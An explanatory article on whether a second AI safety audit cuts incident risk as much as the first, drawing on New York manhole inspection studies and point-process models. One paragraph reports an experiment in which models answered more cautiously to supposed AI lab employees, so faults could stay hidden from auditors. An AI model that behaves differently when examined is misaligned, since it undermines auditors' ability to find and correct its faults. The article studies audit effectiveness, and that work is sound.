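# Repeated safety audits of one AI system: does a second audit cut incident risk as much as the first?

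## What it means for a second audit to work less well than the first

An AI safety audit is a structured examination of an AI system, by people outside the team that built it, to find faults that could cause harm. Auditors may test how a chatbot answers dangerous questions, try to break its safeguards, or read the developer's records and interview its staff. A system that stays in use can be audited more than once, and the second audit may not prevent as many harmful events as the first. It might prevent fewer because the first auditors may have already found the faults that were easiest to find, but it might do as well because the second auditors can start from the first report.

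People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve it for rigorous outside checks of a developer's safety claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They judged that nothing fully meeting that description existed at the end of 2025. They found a patchwork of voluntary, mostly one-off assessments, in which most evaluators used the same interface as ordinary customers. The broader sense of the word includes those assessments, as well as the work of internal auditors who answer to a company's board and not to its engineers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe that arrangement in detail in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

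A deployed system also includes more than its model. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the language model, another hosts it, a client company adds safety filters and its own documents, and users' settings shape it further. Auditors who look only at the model can miss a fault that arises from how these parts interact.

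As of December 2026, developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the safety documents that developers publish about their models) and classed 68% of them as internal. External testing was limited, and developers funded part of it. It may soon increase, because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

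### How an audit lowers risk

An audit lowers risk when the auditors find a fault in the system, the developer fixes it, and fewer incidents follow. A fault is a property of the system, such as a coding assistant's tendency to delete files that nobody asked it to touch. An incident is a harmful event in use, such as the loss of a user's files. One fault can cause many incidents a year or none, so the number of faults that auditors find is a poor measure of the number of incidents they prevent.

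The steps multiply. Suppose the file-deleting fault causes 2 incidents a year. The auditors have a 60% chance of finding it (their detection probability for that fault), the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it once they report it, and the fix stops 90% of the incidents. The expected saving is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.54 incidents a year. For a system with many faults, the expected saving is the sum

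Σ *r* × *d* × *f* × *b*,

where, for each fault, *r* is the number of incidents it causes in a year, *d* the chance that the auditors find it, *f* the chance that the developer then fixes it, and *b* the share of its incidents that the fix stops. The sum assumes that each incident has a single fault behind it and that repairs break nothing else, which real software does not always respect. But it makes one thing plain. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Auditors who find nothing, or whose findings nobody acts on, leave the system's risk where it was.

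Finding a fault is harder when the system behaves differently under examination. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious with supposed AI lab employees. A fault that shows up with customers could therefore stay hidden from an auditor whom the model treats as a lab employee.

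The evidence is mixed on whether developers fix what audits find. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety issues that developers then addressed before release. The wider record looks worse. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. This probably overstates the neglect, since a developer that fixes a fault without announcing it counts as not having responded. Still, if developers fixed only the remaining 14%, the reduction in the example above would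 drop from 0.54 incidents a year to about 0.15.

Sometimes the developer who receives the report cannot make the repair. In Neumann and Singh's chatbot, for example, the fault may be in a filter that the client company controls. The government testing and the Belfer count both cover what the company did, but not whether its fixes reduced incidents.

Audits can also change risk without finding anything. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in its statement of purpose, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), that a developer who expects an audit may take more care beforehand. It also warns that people may trust a system too much once it has passed an audit. These effects are hard to divide between a first audit and a second. A developer who expects auditors every year may behave better all year round, and that improvement comes from the whole programme rather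 than from any one audit.

### Three activities that share a name

"Repeat audit" can mean a check that the developer made the fixes, a repeat of the same examination, or a new examination by someone else. There is little reason to expect all three to reduce incident risk equally.

In a fix check, auditors go back to the faults in the first report and test whether the repairs work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, recommend that AI companies do something similar in their own testing, measuring dangerous capabilities before adding safety measures and again afterwards to see whether the measures work. A fix check can catch repairs that failed or were never made, but it will find an unreported fault only by luck.

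The first audit arguably deserves the credit for any incidents a fix check prevents. For example, auditors might report the file-deleting fault in January, but the developer might repair it only after a fix check the following January. If the check gets all the credit for the incidents this repair prevents, second audits will look effective and first audits ineffective, even though the first auditors found the fault.

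A re-run repeats the same tests with the same scope, usually with the same auditor. If the system has not changed, a re-run finds new faults mostly by chance, because language models vary in their answers and a test that missed a fault once may catch it on another try. Re-runs are worthwhile when the system has changed, because an update can make it fail tests it passed before.

A new examination brings in different people with different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. Re-running the first audit can confirm claims, but adding independent methods and expertise requires new people. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and who thinks an audit team has to mirror the development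 team role for role, and that auditors cannot audit a development role that has no counterpart on their team. If he is right, a second team with other skills can find faults that the first team would have missed however long it stayed. Apollo Research argues more generally that several independent audits lower the chance of failure, and that less correlated methods make them more effective.

So second audits could achieve less than first audits when they are re-runs, but not when they are new examinations. A study that pools the two, or counts checks of fixes as second audits, could produce almost any result.

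### What the second audit adds

The effect of a first audit is the difference between a system's incident rate with the audit and the rate the same system would have had over the same period without it. The effect of a second audit is the difference between the incident rate with both audits and the rate the same system would have had over the same period with only the first. Comparing a twice-audited system with one that was never audited would wrongly count the first audit's effect as part of the second's.

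Comparing the year before the second audit with the year after it can mislead just as badly. Suppose a system has 4 incidents in each year, but would have had 6 in the later year without the audit because the company signed up many new customers. The audit prevented 2 incidents, even though the comparison shows no change. The comparison can also overstate an audit's effect. If incidents fall from 4 to 3 because the developer switched to a better model, the audit may have done nothing.

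Even with the right baseline, whether a second audit works less well than the first depends on whether the reduction is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose a system has 8 incidents a year and only audits affect its risk. The first audit halves the rate from 8 to 4, and the second halves it again from 4 to 2. The absolute reduction, meaning the number of incidents an audit prevents per system per year, drops from 4 to 2. The relative reduction, meaning the share of the incident rate just before the audit that the audit removes, is 50% both times.

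Someone paying for audits cares about the absolute scale. If each audit cost $200,000, an invented price, the first would cost $50,000 per incident prevented over a year and the second $100,000. Someone who wants to know whether the auditors have become less effective should look at the relative scale, because the absolute reduction falls even when each audit removes the same share of the remaining incidents. If the first audit removes more than half of the incidents, no second audit can prevent as many, however good the auditors are, unless the risk has risen in between.

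An AI system's incident rate may well rise between audits. Suppose the first audit halves the rate from 8 to 4, preventing 4 incidents. If new users and features then push the rate up to 10, a second halving prevents 5. A second audit can also prevent fewer incidents than the first but remove a larger share of the remaining risk. Cutting the rate from 4 to 1 prevents only 3 incidents, but it is a 75% reduction, compared with 50% for the first audit. A statement that a second inspection "reduced risk less" therefore means very little unless it specifies whether risk reduction is measured by the number of incidents prevented or by the percentage reduction.

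### Finding a fair comparison

The baseline for the second audit is the incident rate the system would have had with only the first. Nobody can observe that rate once the system has gone through the second audit, so investigators have to estimate it from other systems.

One method is to pair each system that had a second audit with one that had only the first, matching them on recorded age, use, number of users and incident history. The average difference in incident rates across the pairs estimates the effect of the second audit. Comparing that with the effect of the first audit requires another set of pairs, which match once-audited systems with never-audited ones.

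Close matches become scarce as the list of traits grows. A propensity score replaces the list with one number, the estimated probability that a unit is inspected, given its recorded traits. The investigator estimates it by fitting a statistical model to past decisions about whom to inspect, and then pairs inspected and uninspected units with the same score, such as 30%. The two units may differ in age and size, but as far as the records show, they were equally likely to be inspected, so the inspection is less likely to be a sign that one was in worse shape than the other. The score can't account for reasons that weren't recorded, such as a smell of burning that led an inspector to choose a site but never went into the database.

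Tomar, Sarkar and colleagues (2012) used this approach in *Multivariate assessment of a repair program* to study inspections and repairs on New York City's secondary electrical grid. They had no randomised experiment, and the structures chosen for inspection differed from the rest, so they used propensity models. They estimated a separate model for each year because the mix of structures inspected changed from year to year.

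In another case, *Building Safer Sites* (2025) matched construction site inspections that followed a complaint with inspections that did not, using firm size, industry, region and past violations. Complaint-driven inspections were associated with a 17.3% reduction in the likelihood of later incidents. Because both groups were inspected, this figure compares two reasons for an inspection. It does not estimate the effect of an inspection compared with no inspection, let alone what a second inspection adds to the first.

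Matching also needs many similar units, and frontier AI has few. Many businesses may run the same model, but they hardly count as separate cases because they share its faults and one repair by the developer can reach them all. Power networks have more such units. Manhattan alone has about 53,000 manholes and similar access points to its underground grid. In the best-known direct comparison of first and second inspections, which used data from Manhattan, Ertekin, Rudin and McCormick (2015) report in *Reactive point processes* that a manhole's second inspection reduced its vulnerability less than the first.

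## The New York manhole inspections and what they showed

Con Edison, which supplies New York City with electricity, has about 94,000 miles of underground cable in the city, and parts of the network date from the 1880s. The low-voltage part, called the secondary grid, runs under every street and connects each building and streetlight. Its insulation breaks down over the years and can catch fire, sending smoke and flames out through the manholes. Con Edison calls these failures manhole events. They range from flickering lights and burnt-out wires to fires and explosions, and Con Edison's inspectors try to prevent them.

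For most of its history the company repaired this equipment after it failed. In 2004 it began to inspect manholes in advance. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes the programme and some of its results. The state requires every manhole to be inspected at least once every five years. Workers also make ad hoc inspections. They may fill in an inspection form when they are already down a manhole for another reason, such as connecting a new cable to a building. By the end of 2009 all of Manhattan's roughly 53,000 manholes had been inspected at least once.

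An inspector who finds a fault gives the repair a level:

- Level I is urgent, and the worker has to do it before leaving the manhole.
- Level II has to follow within a year.
- Level III has to follow within three years.
- Level IV is usually major infrastructure work, such as enlarging the manhole or rearranging its cables on racks. It goes on a waiting list with no deadline.

Ertekin and colleagues report that in one year of the programme, about a quarter of inspections led to a level I repair, another quarter led to level II, III or IV work, and half found nothing to fix.

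Two inspection forms can come from a single job. Rudin and colleagues reproduce the record of a manhole in Chinatown, which includes five forms. Workers filled in the first on 25 January 2005, when they made an urgent repair, and the second on 27 January, when they found nothing. The second inspection was probably the end of the same job, so scoring it against the first would make it look useless. The third and fourth forms are from 23 and 24 March 2009, and the fifth is from 12 September 2009. These dates fit the manhole's history of failures, which includes a partial outage on 9 January 2005 and smoking on 23 March, 10 September and 11 September 2009. In the fifth inspection, logged as repairs or a follow-up, workers found work at three levels, including another urgent repair.

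### How the researchers compared manholes

A controlled experiment would have picked some manholes for inspection at random and left the others uninspected. Rudin and colleagues considered this impossible because the grid needs continual maintenance. Randomizing the order of inspections within each five-year cycle would have met the state's rule, but manholes with known problems would have had to wait for their randomly assigned turn.

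Comparing the whole grid before and after 2004 would not have isolated the effect of inspections either. *Manhole Safety*, a trade-press article in T&D World, explains that the number of manhole events has historically followed the amount of salt spread on roads, because salty water washes down onto the cables. A mild winter could therefore make an inspection programme look successful. Con Edison was also replacing solid manhole covers with vented ones, which let gas escape before pressure builds up. Rudin and colleagues calculated that a manhole's chance of a serious event fell from 1.58% a year to 0.74% once it had a vented cover. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed some of that reduction to inspections.

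Instead, the researchers compared inspected manholes with similar uninspected ones, which required an estimate of each manhole's risk. A team from Columbia University and MIT, working with Con Edison engineers, built a database of past events from trouble tickets, the notes dispatchers type while directing a repair crew. Ertekin and colleagues count 213,504 records for 53,525 manholes between 1995 and 2010. The notes were messy, with more than 38 spellings of "service box", a type of manhole. The team trained software to sort the tickets into serious events, possible warning signs and irrelevant entries.

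*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, describes the next step, which was to rank the manholes by risk. The researchers trained a model to predict, from each manhole's record up to the end of one year, whether it would have a serious event the following year. They then applied the model to newer records. A manhole's past events and the number and age of its cables were important predictors. In a test on the Bronx, the top 10% of the ranked manholes accounted for 44% of the serious events of 2009. This was far better than chance, but more than half of the serious events were at lower-ranked manholes.

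The researchers divided the ranking into bands by "vulnerability", their word for a manhole's risk of having an event: the 5,000 most vulnerable manholes, those ranked 5,001 to 12,000, and so on. Within each band, they used propensity scores to form the pairs. The ranking estimates how likely a manhole is to fail, while the propensity score estimates how likely it is to be inspected. Two manholes might both rank around 3,000th but have different propensity scores because one is on a street where crews are always connecting new buildings. That manhole gets ad hoc inspections, while the other is not inspected until its scheduled time.

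### What the inspections and repairs achieved

The main results come from 2008, when most manholes were having their first inspection. Among the 5,000 most vulnerable manholes, Rudin and colleagues found about 25% fewer events, serious and minor combined, after level I repairs. Events also fell by a statistically significant amount in most of the other vulnerability bands.

The 25% applies to inspections that found something urgent and fixed it on the spot. The average inspection must have achieved less, since half of them found nothing. If a quarter of the inspections in this band led to level I repairs, as in the year that Ertekin and colleagues describe, and nothing else the inspectors did made a difference, the average inspection would have prevented about 6% of events. The true figure could well be higher, because the worst manholes probably need urgent repairs more often and the less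 urgent repairs may help too.

The comparison may also understate the effect of a level I repair. Every repaired manhole had an urgent fault, but only some manholes in the comparison group would have had one. The repaired group therefore probably started in worse condition, unless the ranking and the propensity scores had already accounted for the difference.

For level IV work, the researchers paired each manhole that needed it with one that did not, and counted serious events after the inspection. In the most vulnerable band, serious events were over one and a half times as likely in the manholes that needed the work. The difference was in the same direction in every band, but was statistically significant only in some.

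This is good evidence that inspectors could recognise manholes at higher risk, even among those the model had ranked as similar. It doesn't show whether level IV repairs work, because it compares manholes that needed the repairs with manholes that did not, and the repairs had only been put on a waiting list. At that stage, the inspections had identified risks without lowering them.

Four Con Edison employees co-wrote the 2014 article, and the company helped to fund the 2015 paper by Ertekin and colleagues, so neither is an outside evaluation of the programme.

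### The second inspection

The published evidence on second inspections is part of one sentence. Ertekin and colleagues write that, for manholes with at least two inspections, the second "does not lead to the same reduction in vulnerability" as the first. They give no effect size, confidence interval or number of manholes. Their cited source is a matched-pairs study, *Treatment Effect of Repairs to an Electrical Grid*, which Rebecca Passonneau, Cynthia Rudin and three colleagues presented at a workshop in San Diego in August 2011.

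The workshop was part of KDD, a data mining conference. KDD's call for papers, *Data Mining Applications in Sustainability* (2011), allowed up to nine pages for completed work and six for ongoing or preliminary research, with 13 days between the submission deadline and the decision. *Papers & Code*, Rudin's list of her own publications, includes no later, extended version of the study. The workshop paper is hard to find, and neither the 2014 article nor the 2015 paper repeats its figures for second inspections. The size of the difference therefore remains unchecked, and the second inspection may have done anywhere from almost nothing to 90% as much as the first.

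Chance is also a possible explanation. Rudin and colleagues give a 1.58% chance of a serious event in a year for manholes before they got vented covers. At that rate, 1,000 manholes that had a second inspection would have about 16 serious events a year. A 25% reduction would be 4 events, about as much as the total would vary by chance from year to year. Counting minor events too would help, but comparing two reductions takes more data than measuring one.

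It is also unclear whether the finding refers to the absolute or the relative reduction. If every round of inspections prevented 25% of the remaining events, the second round would still prevent fewer events than the first. If the 2011 study measured reductions as percentages, its result would be more informative, because a constant percentage effect could not explain it.

The programme's timing also limits what the study could have compared. The first five-year cycle ended only in 2009 and the workshop took place in mid-2011, so many of the second inspections available by then were probably ad hoc visits or follow-ups, like the ones in Chinatown, rather than second scheduled inspections. Ertekin and colleagues note that a manhole can be inspected many times in a short period while work on it continues. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be auditors who come back the same week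 to finish their tests, or who return to check a repair.

### Fading and diminishing returns

Ertekin and colleagues used the finding to support their hypothesis that the effect of an inspection wears off over time, not to argue that repeat inspections are less worthwhile. The programme was too new for them to observe the effect wearing off directly. The claim that an inspection's effect fades is different from the claim that repeat inspections have diminishing returns, and evidence for one can count against the other.

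If the effect of an inspection fades over time, manholes whose only inspection was four years ago should have more events than similar manholes whose only inspection was last year. Diminishing returns would mean that a second inspection lowers risk by less than the first did.

To see how they can conflict, suppose a manhole's risk starts at 100 on some scale and any inspection brings it down to 75. If the effect never fades, the risk is still 75 at the second inspection, which then achieves nothing. If the risk has risen back to 90, the second inspection lowers it by 15. If it has returned to 100, the second inspection lowers it by 25, as much as the first did. In this example, the second inspection achieves less when more of the first one's effect remains, so a weak second inspection is a sign that the first one's effect lasted.

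It is therefore not obvious how the finding supports the idea that an inspection's effect fades, and Ertekin and colleagues do not explain. They may have had other results from the workshop paper in mind. When they built a mathematical model on the Manhattan data, they assumed that the effect of an inspection fades and that several inspections close together have a limited combined effect.

Sorting the second inspections by the time since the first could separate the two explanations. If fading is the explanation, a second inspection should work about as well as the first after several years but add very little after two days. If the first inspectors permanently removed most of the faults that anyone could find, the second inspection should do less even after a long gap. Old cables would make the results somewhat harder to interpret, because their insulation keeps decaying and new faults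 look the same as a repair that has worn off. Neither the 2014 article nor the 2015 paper breaks the results down this way.

This difference affects when to inspect again. If the effect of an inspection fades, it makes sense to wait until enough of it has gone before returning to the same manhole. If the first inspectors found all the faults their methods could detect, waiting does not help much, and it might be better to send someone with different methods or to inspect another manhole.

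### Which manholes came first

In 2012 some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Multivariate assessment of a repair program*, the study that used a separate propensity model for each year. Passonneau, Tomar and colleagues examined whether repairs after an inspection reduced later service disruptions, both minor and serious. They estimated the effect by adding together many simple statistical rules, each a weak predictor alone. Repairs were more beneficial earlier in the five-year cycle. The researchers link this to Con Edison's tendency to inspect structures with known problems first.

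This makes it harder to attribute the second-inspection result simply to repetition. In the follow-up, the benefit of repairs depended on when in the cycle they happened, and that pattern could arise even if no manhole were inspected more than once. For example, suppose inspectors visit 1,000 bad manholes in the first year and their repairs prevent 10 events. In the fifth year, they visit 1,000 sound manholes and prevent 2. The later inspections prevent a fifth as many events, although all of them are first inspections. Because a manhole's second inspection always comes after its first, this trend can look like an effect of repetition if a study doesn't account for when inspections took place.

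The 2011 study avoids part of the problem if it took its first and second inspections from the same group of manholes, as the description by Ertekin and colleagues suggests. But a manhole's condition may have changed between inspections for reasons unrelated to the inspections. Ertekin and colleagues found that a manhole is most likely to have another event soon after the last one, and that this extra risk declines over the following weeks. An inspection that follows an event can therefore seem to cause a drop in risk that would have happened anyway. If first inspections followed events more often than second inspections did, they would look more effective for that reason alone.

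The comparison group may also have changed. Over the cycle, the manholes still waiting for a first inspection were increasingly those that Con Edison had not prioritized, and by the end of 2009 there were none left. Comparing manholes that had a second inspection in 2008 with uninspected ones would make the second inspections look less effective, because the uninspected manholes were unusually safe. Matching within vulnerability bands removes some of this bias, but it can only correct for differences that appear in the records. Second inspections could therefore look worse than first inspections in these data even if inspectors found and fixed faults equally well on both visits.

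## How inspection effects fade and reach a floor

Ertekin and colleagues call their mathematical model of the Manhattan manholes a reactive point process. In this model, a manhole's risk jumps after each event, drops after each inspection that leads to a repair, and then drifts back towards its usual level. They built it to predict failures in the short term and to compare inspection schedules by simulation. The model includes formulas for fading and saturation (a limit on how far inspections close together can push risk down), so readers can use them to calculate when a second inspection would appear to have little effect.

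### The formula

A point process is a mathematical description of events that happen at random moments. The simplest kind has a constant rate, such as one event every ten years on average. In a reactive point process the rate depends on what has happened to the manhole so far:

λ(*t*) = λ₀ × (1 + *g*₁(*E*) − *g*₃(*I*) + *C*₁ × *h*)

where *E* = Σ *g*₂(*t* − *t*ₑ) and *I* = Σ *g*₄(*t* − *s*ᵢ).

- λ(*t*) is the rate of events at time *t*, and λ₀ is the baseline rate, for a manhole with no past events or inspections.
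- *t*ₑ stands for the time of a past event. *g*₂ is the extra risk that remains from that event, and *E* adds it up over all past events.
- *s*ᵢ stands for the time of a past inspection. *g*₄ is the protection that remains from that inspection, and *I* adds it up over all past inspections.
- *g*₁ and *g*₃ are the saturation functions. They turn the sums *E* and *I* into the actual rise and the actual drop in the rate.
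- *C*₁ is a permanent rise for manholes that have ever had an event, so *h* is 1 for those manholes and 0 for the rest.

Everything inside the outer brackets is a multiple of the baseline. If *g*₃ is 0.137, inspections lower the rate by 13.7% of baseline, or 13.7 points for short.

The decay functions *g*₂ and *g*₄ have the same shape, a constant divided by 1 + exp(*kt*), where exp(*kt*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *kt* and *t* is now the number of days since the event or inspection. They start at half the constant and fall towards zero, faster when *k* is larger. The saturation functions start nearly straight and then flatten, so doubling *I* less than doubles the drop.

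Without the flattening, the model can predict an impossible drop in risk. In one of the paper's demonstrations, each inspection takes 12.5 points off the rate on the day it happens. Eight inspections on the same day would then bring the risk to zero, which no amount of inspecting could do for a grid with century-old cables. A saturation function in a model is not evidence that anyone has observed diminishing returns, because modellers also cap summed effects for purely mathematical reasons. *Network Estimation from Point Process Data*, a 2018 paper on the theory of such models, uses a cap to stop predicted counts from growing without limit.

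### Which parts came from data

The terms for events did come from data. The researchers took manholes that had just had an event and calculated how often another followed, day by day, using only events far enough apart that earlier ones would not interfere. To capture the decline over the following weeks, they fitted

*g*₂(*t*) = 11.62 / (1 + exp(0.039*t*))

and

*g*₁(*x*) = 16.98 × (1 − log(1 + exp(−0.15*x*)) / log 2),

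with a baseline of 0.00024 events a day, or about one every 11 years, and a *C*₁ of 0.0512.

On the day of a manhole's first event, *g*₂ is 5.81, which *g*₁ converts to a rise of 8.4, so the rate goes to about 9.5 times the baseline. After 28 days, *g*₂ has fallen to half its initial value. If a second event followed the first immediately, *E* would double, but the rise would only go from 8.4 to 13.0, so the second event would add a little over half as much as the first. The researchers saw the same flattening in the raw data when they plotted the chance of another event against the combined effect of recent ones.

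They could not do the same for inspections because the programme was too new, so they set *g*₃ and *g*₄ in consultation with domain experts. They say that under their settings an inspection retains 85% of its initial effect after a year, on average, and that this agrees with a short-term empirical study. The printed formulas do not quite match that figure. The formulas give 68% for urgent repairs (level I in the previous section, also called Type I in the paper) and 88% for the other levels.

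The longer-term settings could not have come from Con Edison's records, which cover only about six years of inspections. Under these settings, the effect of a level I repair disappears after about 3,000 days (eight years), and the effect of the other repairs disappears after about 7,000 days (19 years).

Ertekin and colleagues tested the model's predictions against serious manhole events in 2010. The model ranked manholes by risk more accurately than a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting failures. The Cox model counted past events but did not let their effects fade smoothly, so the result supports the idea that the risk from an event wears off. The result provides little evidence about inspections. The researchers assumed diminishing returns for inspections when they built the model, partly because of the matched-pairs finding about second inspections, so the model cannot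 confirm them.

### Two repairs, close together and far apart

The settings can still show what fading and saturation would do if they worked roughly as assumed. In the simulation, the strength of each repair varies at random. With that random term at zero, the formula for a level I repair is

*g*₄(*t*) = 83.7989 × 0.0035 / (1 + exp(0.0018*t*)) = 0.2933 / (1 + exp(0.0018*t*)),

and the saturation function is

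*g*₃(*x*) = 0.4 × (1 − log(1 + exp(−3.75*x*)) / log 2).

Ertekin and colleagues give *g*₄ a minus sign and print *g*₃ with −3.75 in the text but +3.75 under a graph. With −3.75, *x* must be positive, or inspections would raise the risk.

On the day of the first repair, *t* is 0 and *g*₄ is 0.2933 / 2, or 0.1466. Then:

- 3.75 × 0.1466 = 0.550, and exp(−0.550) = 0.577
- log(1.577) / log 2 = 0.657
- 0.4 × (1 − 0.657) = 0.137

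The first repair lowers the rate by 13.7 points, from 100% of baseline to 86.3%.

A second level I repair on the same day doubles *I* to 0.2933:

- 3.75 × 0.2933 = 1.100, and exp(−1.100) = 0.333
- log(1.333) / log 2 = 0.415
- 0.4 × (1 − 0.415) = 0.234

Together the repairs lower the rate by 23.4 points, so the second adds only 9.7.

If the second repair comes five years (1,825 days) later, the first repair's *g*₄ has shrunk to 0.2933 / (1 + exp(3.285)), or 0.0106. Applying *g*₃ to that value gives a drop of 1.1 points. The new repair raises *I* to 0.1572 and the total drop to 14.5 points, so it adds 13.4 points, almost as much as the first repair did.

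| Repair | Drop remaining from the first repair (points) | Further drop on the day (points) | Further drop as a share of the rate just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 13.7 | 13.7% |
| Second, same day | 13.7 | 9.7 | 11.2% |
| Second, one year later | 9.8 | 10.9 | 12.1% |
| Second, five years later | 1.1 | 13.4 | 13.6% |

The repairs in the table differ only in their spacing. On both the absolute and relative scales, that spacing determines whether the second repair looks weak.

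In these formulas, saturation weakens the second repair, and fading gradually restores its strength. If *g*₃ were a straight line, the second repair would lower the rate by as much as the first, whatever the gap between them. If effects never faded, the second would add 9.7 points even after a gap of 20 years.

The settings also limit how much spacing can explain. At worst, the second level I repair achieves 71% of the first one's immediate drop. If real second inspections achieved only half as much as first ones, or were still much weaker after five years, overlap of this size could not be the only cause. The first inspectors might, for example, have already dealt with most of the faults they could find.

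The immediate drop in risk also makes the second repair look weaker than it is. Over the full duration of its effect, the first repair prevents as many events as the manhole would normally have in 113 days. A second repair on the same day prevents another 95 days' worth, or 84% as many. The gap narrows over time because, as both effects shrink, their sum returns to the steeper part of *g*₃, where the second repair adds nearly its full value. A study that counted events for several years after each inspection would therefore find a smaller difference than one that stopped after a month.

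### The floor

As *I* grows, the logarithm in *g*₃ approaches zero and *g*₃ approaches 0.4. A third level I repair on the same day would lower the rate by another 6.4 points, and ten such repairs would lower it by 39.8 points in total. Inspections can't push the rate below 60% of baseline, however many there are. The rate stays a little higher for a manhole that has had an event, because *C*₁ and any remaining extra risk from the event are added.

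The researchers chose the 60% floor. If they had used 0.8 instead of 0.4, the floor would have been 20%. Real manholes probably have a floor too, because inspectors can't see every weak point in a cable and new faults keep developing, but nobody has measured it.

The formula also implies that the number of points an inspection removes does not depend on how high the rate is. Just after an event, when the fitted curves put the rate at about 9.5 times baseline, a level I repair would still remove only 13.7 points, or 1.4% of the risk. That seems too little if the worker has just replaced the burnt cable. *An Ephemerally Self-Exciting Point Process* (2018) describes a different rule for water pipes, under which a failure raises the risk of further failures only until the repair. A repair soon after a failure would then be unusually valuable. The same paper points out that Ertekin and colleagues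 treat inspection times as set by management. In their model, events do not trigger manhole inspections, although they often seem to have done so in Manhattan.

The simulated inspections have the same mix of outcomes as the real ones. Half find nothing to fix and leave the risk unchanged. A quarter lead to repairs below level I and lower the rate by 15.6 points. Averaged over all outcomes, a first inspection lowers the rate by 7.3 points, and a second on the same day lowers it by 6.2. This drop in effect is smaller than in the table because half of the first inspections had no effect for the second to overlap with.

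The simulation draws these outcomes independently at each visit, so a manhole that had an urgent repair yesterday has the same 50% chance of needing a repair today as one that nobody has opened for five years. The simulation therefore includes overlapping effects, but not the possibility that the first inspectors left fewer faults to find.

### Choosing an inspection cycle

Ertekin and colleagues used these settings to compare "bright-line" policies, under which every manhole gets one scheduled inspection in each *Y*-year cycle. They simulated about 53,500 manholes over 20 years, with *Y* ranging from 1 to 20. Each scheduled inspection fell at a random time within the cycle, and the simulation included three more ad hoc inspections a day across the whole grid. The researchers first ran one full cycle and used the resulting risks as the starting point, so that the grid would not begin uninspected.

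Shortening the cycle from six years to four prevented about 100 events a year. To weigh this against the price of the extra inspections, they proposed choosing the *Y* that minimises

*C*_E × *N*_E(*Y*, *T*) + *C*_I × *P* × *T* / *Y*,

where *C*_E is the cost of an event, *C*_I the cost of an inspection, *P* the number of manholes, *T* the number of years, and *N*_E(*Y*, *T*) the number of events the simulation predicts over that time. Ad hoc inspections do not appear because their number is the same under every policy.

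With 53,500 manholes, a six-year cycle takes about 8,900 scheduled inspections a year and a four-year cycle about 13,400. The shorter cycle therefore adds roughly 4,500 inspections a year, or 45 for each event prevented. On these figures, it saves money if an average event costs more than 45 times as much as an inspection. Events vary so much in severity, though, that the average is only a rough guide.

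Rudin and colleagues appear to report the same result in their 2014 article, but with the change reversed. They write that going from a four-year cycle to a six-year one would prevent about 100 events a year and require about 4,000 more inspections. This must be a slip, because a longer cycle means fewer inspections, and they explain in the same article that more inspections lead to fewer events.

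A rough calculation gives a similar answer without simulation. In these settings, the average inspection, including clean ones, prevents as many events as a manhole normally has in about 114 days. At the fitted baseline rate, 4,500 extra inspections a year would prevent about 125 events if their effects never overlapped, and somewhat fewer if they did. The figure of 100 therefore follows largely from the assumed strength of an inspection, and would roughly halve if real inspections were half as effective. The simulation is a reasonable way to work out what the experts' beliefs imply for the schedule, but it provides no new evidence that those beliefs are right.

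### What an AI version would need

None of these numbers should be applied to AI. The 60% floor and the eight-year fade are educated guesses about underground cables, and an AI version of the formula would need its own value for every term.

The first is the baseline incident rate, which requires measuring how much people use the system as well as counting incidents. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system with more users has more opportunities to fail, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable system. Rates are even harder to estimate for rare harms. The paper notes that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes for self-driving cars takes hundreds of millions of miles.

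The counts are incomplete as well. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats public databases built from news reports as a lower bound on harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how investigators might turn such counts into rates. It divides self-driving incidents by miles driven in California, and it estimates deepfake use from the popularity of open-source tools on the software site GitHub. It also corrects for reports that arrive days or months after the incident. This would matter for judging audits, because an incident that happened before an audit but entered the database afterwards would make the audit look less effective.

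Even the direction of the event terms is uncertain for an AI system. A manhole fire damages nearby cables and raises the risk of another fire. An AI incident might similarly raise the risk by showing other people how to misuse the system, but it might also lower the risk by prompting the developer to fix the fault.

The audit terms would need an initial drop, a floor, the share of audits that lead to no repair, and a rule for fading. A smooth curve based on the number of days since the audit may be the wrong shape for that rule. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about AI systems often goes out of date in jumps. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a fairness audit of language models over 13 months. The one model still available under its original name had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. In such cases *g*₄ might depend more on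 the updates since the audit than on the time elapsed. But Facchini measured whether an audit's results still described the model, not whether its fixes still prevented incidents, and an update can make the results obsolete while leaving the fixes intact.

Researchers can simulate AI systems before they have these measurements, as long as they state which values they assumed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, evaluators, customers and regulators, and assumes that spending on safety lowers the chance of an incident. The paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real systems will do.

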